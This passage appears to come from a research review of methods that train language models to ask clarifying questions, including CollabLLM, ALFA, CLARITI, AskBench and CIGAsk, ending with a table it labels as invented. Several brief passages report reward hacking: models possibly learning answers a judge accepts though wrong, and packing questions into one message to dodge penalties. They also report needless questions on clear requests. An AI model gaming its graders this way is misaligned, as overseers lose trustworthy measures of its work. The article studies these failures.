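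Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculated about this in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, and *STaR-GATE* (2024) made a similar point a few months earlier. *Knowing but Not Showing* also names the rewards as the cause, but it tested already trained models and did not vary their training.

### Evidence for the explanation

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code immediately, but the code also removes common words, which the user never requested. The other reply asks about the user's preferences first. A judge model rated the reply with immediate code more helpful, although the code was wrong. This is only one pair of replies.

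In a larger test, Zhang and colleagues had a reward model, trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, choose between clarifying questions, and then trained three small models on its choices. They scored the final answers with F1, which compares the model's answers with the ones different users wanted. Scores rose by 2.4 points for Llama 2 and 0.7 for Gemma, and fell by 0.6 for Llama 3. When the researchers instead chose questions by what happened after the user replied, all three models gained 5 to 7 points. A question's appeal on its own is evidently a poor guide to its usefulness. But the reward model was only choosing between questions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would prefer an answer to a question.

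*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) looked at preference tuning more directly by having models write the next message in real emotional-support conversations. Mistral asked a follow-up question in 20.0% of messages before preference tuning and 16.0% after it, while the human supporters did so in 27.9%. The fall is in the expected direction, but the margins of error overlap. Mistral rarely asked questions to check what the person meant, either before tuning (0.5%) or after it (0.9%), while the human supporters did so in 3.1% of messages.

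Preference tuning can't explain why those questions were already so rare before it began. The examples that models imitate earlier in training may contain few of them. Preference tuning also doesn't explain why some models ask willingly but about the wrong fact, as many did in the logic problems.

### Rating a question by what happens next

If raters see too little of the conversation, one remedy is to show them more. Zhang and colleagues started with questions that have several accepted answers and simulated one user for each answer. For example, when two users ask about the highest-paid football player, one means soccer and the other means American football. Each simulated user replies to a candidate clarifying question, and the model then answers. The candidate's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. A direct answer is scored the same way and wins ties, which discourages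 needless questions.

The training improved the model's questions much more than its decisions about when to ask. The gains of 5 to 7 points came from models that always asked. When Llama 2 could choose, it asked in 56% of cases, and its choices agreed with AmbigQA's labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random at the same rate. It did somewhat better at answering directly when the question was clear and its answer was right, at 61.9% against 55.4% for random choice.

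Some of the gain may also be artificial, because the simulated user was given the right answer and could hint at it. Always asking raised Llama 2's score on clear questions from 25.4 to 38.3, although there was nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help models recover correct answers even then, but hints could also explain the increase. Although the researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, a reply can narrow down the possibilities without stating it. They also used different simulators for training and testing, which guards against the model learning one simulator's patterns. But both simulators were given the answer, which a real person asking the question usually doesn't know.

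CollabLLM looks further ahead. For each possible reply, it simulates the next two turns several times and scores the resulting conversations:

reward = task success − penalty for length + judge's rating of engagement

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. They report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance, but the absolute gains are small. The share of maths problems solved rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, or eight more problems out of 200, and the share of coding problems from 11% to 13%. Engagement ratings rose far more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 for document editing, but the training reward included an engagement rating. GPT-4o-mini also played the user in both training and testing.

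A study with 201 people gives better evidence that the gain extends beyond the simulator, at least for writing. Participants who wrote documents with CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the untrained model. Those who used the prompted model took longer than either group, partly because it asked unnecessary questions. However, one participant complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

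### Training on the qualities of a good clinical question

*Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions* (Li, Mun and colleagues, 2025) rates the question itself on six separate qualities instead of one overall impression. Under its criteria, any question should be clear, focused on a specific gap and answerable by the person. A clinical question should also be medically accurate, relevant to the diagnosis and free of wording that steers towards one disease.

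ALFA starts with questions that people asked on a medical forum. A language model rewrites each question to be better or worse in one of six qualities, such as clarity, and a judge model checks that the rewrite made the intended change. The researchers then train a separate model on each quality and combine the six models.

They tested ALFA in MediQ's simulated consultations, replacing only the part that writes questions. On 302 cases drawn from the same forum, accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter Llama rose from 72.5% to 88.1%, which cut errors by 56.6%. But the same model reached 85.1% by imitating the forum's original questions, so the six qualities added only three points, or nine cases. Most of the improvement came simply from training on medical questions. The qualities made a larger difference to the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 79.0% with imitation and 87.8% with ALFA.

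The part of the system that makes the diagnosis stayed the same, so training could not damage its medical knowledge. It scored 88.1% with ALFA's questions and 86.75% with full information. The paper attributes the higher score to "emergent reasoning abilities", but the difference is four cases and could easily be chance.

ALFA also shows that a judge's preference is not enough to measure whether questions help. GPT-4o preferred one version's questions to the untrained model's 98% of the time, but that version led to the right diagnosis less often (84.4% of cases) than another version that won only 65% of comparisons (86.75%). Medical experts also preferred the first version's questions, 86.3% of the time, so GPT-4o's taste doesn't fully explain the mismatch. Li, Mun and colleagues suggest that the simulated patients often couldn't answer the better questions, because their records contained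 only what people on the forum had thought to ask.

On MedQA exam cases, which were not used in training, ALFA generally matched or beat a version trained simply on "better" and "worse" questions. This supports separating the qualities of a good question. The main results don't include the number of questions each patient answered, so a gain in accuracy could have come with longer consultations.

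### Rewarding questions that matter and that users can answer

For software tasks, Vijayvargiya and colleagues based their rewards on the information agents turned out to need. They ran an agent on 700 incomplete bug reports and used Shapley values, which divide credit among several factors, to estimate how much each type of information contributed to success. Details of the error contributed most, followed by details of how to implement the fix, but this order is tentative because the margins of error overlap.

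The reward has four equal parts, which check that the report doesn't already answer the questions, that the questions are specific to the problem, that the user is likely to know the answers, and that the questions seek an important type of information. A set of questions that fails an early check gets no credit for the later ones. Otherwise, a model could score well on the third check by asking for facts already in the report.

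The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model called CLARITI and tested its questions on 250 incomplete reports. A separate coding agent received the answers and attempted the repair.

| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| Imitation training only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

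CLARITI solved three more tasks than GPT-5, so the two are effectively tied, but it asked 41% fewer questions. It closed 75% of the gap between the agent's scores with incomplete and complete reports. The paper's figure of 88% is CLARITI's score as a percentage of the score with complete reports, so it includes tasks the agent could solve without asking.

This experiment separates training from testing better than most of these studies do. The training reports came from different software projects than the test reports, and a different model judged the questions in each stage. Some overlap remains because the researchers estimated which information matters using the same collection of 500 reports that supplied the test. All the test reports were incomplete, so the experiment doesn't show how often CLARITI would interrupt someone whose report was complete.

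The reasons for the gain are less clear. Removing the reward for answerability cut success from 36.8% to 24.4%, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%. The imitation-trained model had the highest share of answerable questions of the three models, 38.2%, but solved only 24.2% of tasks. The paper also argues that the information people omit most often isn't the most valuable. Its table lists error details as missing from 65% of reports, while its text gives that figure for expected behaviour. If the table is right, the most commonly missing information is also the most valuable, which contradicts the paper's argument.

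### Rewarding a model for working through a checklist

AskBench, released in February 2026, turns ordinary exam questions into incomplete ones and keeps a checklist of what is missing. A case about a 65-year-old man with diabetes and acute chest pain, for example, becomes one about "a patient" with chest pain. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, use the checklist as a reward:

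| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers too early | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the checklist | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of it | 1.0 |
| Gives a correct final answer | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong final answer | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

With this training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on AskBench's incomplete questions rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. Among conversations that reached an answer, the share in which the model obtained everything on the checklist before answering rose from 21.4% to 67.9%. Accuracy also rose on an adapted version of QuestBench's maths problems, from 32.0% to 53.9%.

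The same Qwen3-30B model gave the rewards, simulated the user and graded the test, so the trained model could have learned behavior that only Qwen3-30B scores highly. Zhao and colleagues checked 50 conversations with two other judges. The judges agreed on at least 96% of final answers, but on only 60% to 80% of the checklist decisions made during the conversation. A fourth judge also ranked the trained model above the original. These checks make it likely that much of the gain on incomplete questions is real.

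The scores on complete questions are harder to believe. Accuracy on MedQA rose from 65.3% to 93.6%, and a related model trained to correct false claims reached 99.2%, above the 94.3% of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models may have learned to write answers that the judge accepts even when they are wrong, or their training data may have included the test questions. The checks with other judges covered only the incomplete questions. Since MedQA is multiple choice, a program could compare the chosen options with the answer key to check whether the judge accepted wrong answers.

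Imitation training also made the model ask about more of the checklist, but it had a clearer drawback, as the model's HealthBench score fell from 52.6% to 24.7%. A tester who looked only at incomplete questions would have missed this drop.

### More questions on clear requests

A newer method, CIGAsk, rewards both the choice of question and the decision to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measure how much the user's reply helps by removing it from the conversation:

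gain = log P(right answer, with the reply) − log P(right answer, without it)

A fixed copy of the model supplies these probabilities, so the measure doesn't shift during training. A separate bonus adds 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request and subtracts 0.3 for either failing to ask about an ambiguous request or asking about a clear one. Answering a clear request without asking earns no bonus. Going by these values alone, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of ambiguity exceeds one in three.

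The table compares ask rates for the three methods that have figures for both kinds of request. Each test is a set of questions or tasks from another source. For CIGAsk, the "before" rate is the rate after imitation training.

| Method and test | Asks when needed, before → after | Asks on clear requests, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM, Abg-CoQA | 16% → 53% | 10% → 28% |
| AskBench training, IN3 | 65% → 94% | 0% → 38% |
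| CIGAsk, PACIFIC | 0% → 87% | 0% → 26% |

After training, all three models asked more often on clear requests, but CollabLLM and CIGAsk also became better at telling clear requests from unclear ones. CollabLLM was trained on coding and had never seen Abg-CoQA, yet the gap between its ask rates on unclear and clear requests in that dataset grew from 7 to 25 points. With AskBench training, the gap on IN3 shrank from 65 to 57 points. The IN3 rates are consistent with a sample of just 17 vague tasks and eight clear ones, so the 38% ask rate on clear tasks after training may represent only three tasks.

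Even a fairly selective model can ask mostly needless questions if few requests are ambiguous. In PACIFIC, a dataset of questions about financial tables, 16% are ambiguous. Out of 100 requests, CIGAsk would ask clarifying questions on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. GPT-4o played the user in both training and testing, and the researchers retrained the model for each of the three datasets. The results show that the method works on several datasets, but not whether a model trained on one does well on the others.

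Every request in AskBench's training data had something missing, so the model never lost points for questioning a clear one. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found a similar problem in training models to decline unanswerable questions. Accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply when training didn't penalize declining them, and adding the penalty restored much of it. An obvious precaution is therefore to include clear requests in training and penalize the model for questioning them.

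Penalizing each message can also lead a model to pack several questions into one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) had to penalize replies that asked two or more distinct questions in training for clinical counselling. Counting questions as well as messages would reveal when a model combines them.

### An invented before-and-after report

The model and figures below are invented. A developer trains a model to ask more questions, then tests it on 200 incomplete requests and a complete version of each. The test uses a simulated user that was not used in training.

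| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ask rate on incomplete requests | 30% | 85% |
| Ask rate on complete requests | 5% | 35% |
| Questions per incomplete request | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Final sufficiency | 22% | 22% |
| Starting-information score | 40% | 40% |
| Interactive score | 49% | 49% |
| Full-information score | 82% | 79% |

The developer could truthfully report that the model now asks about nearly three times as many incomplete requests. The judge used in training chooses the new questions over the old ones in 81% of comparisons, but a different judge chooses them in only 54%.

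But the model gathers enough information in the same number of cases as before, 44 out of 200. It asks 340 more questions about the incomplete requests and gets no more answers right. It also interrupts 60 more people whose requests were already complete. It closes 23% of the information gap, up from 21%, but only because the full-information score fell by six cases. That drop could be chance, so the developer should repeat the test with more cases before concluding that training damaged the model's knowledge.

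The model now asks something in 170 of the incomplete cases, but 126 of those conversations end without the facts it needs. Reading those 126 would show what to change. If the model mostly asks "Can you give me more details?", the reward should depend on what the reply adds, as in CIGAsk. If it asks about the right things but answers with one fact still missing, a penalty for answering too early would probably help more.
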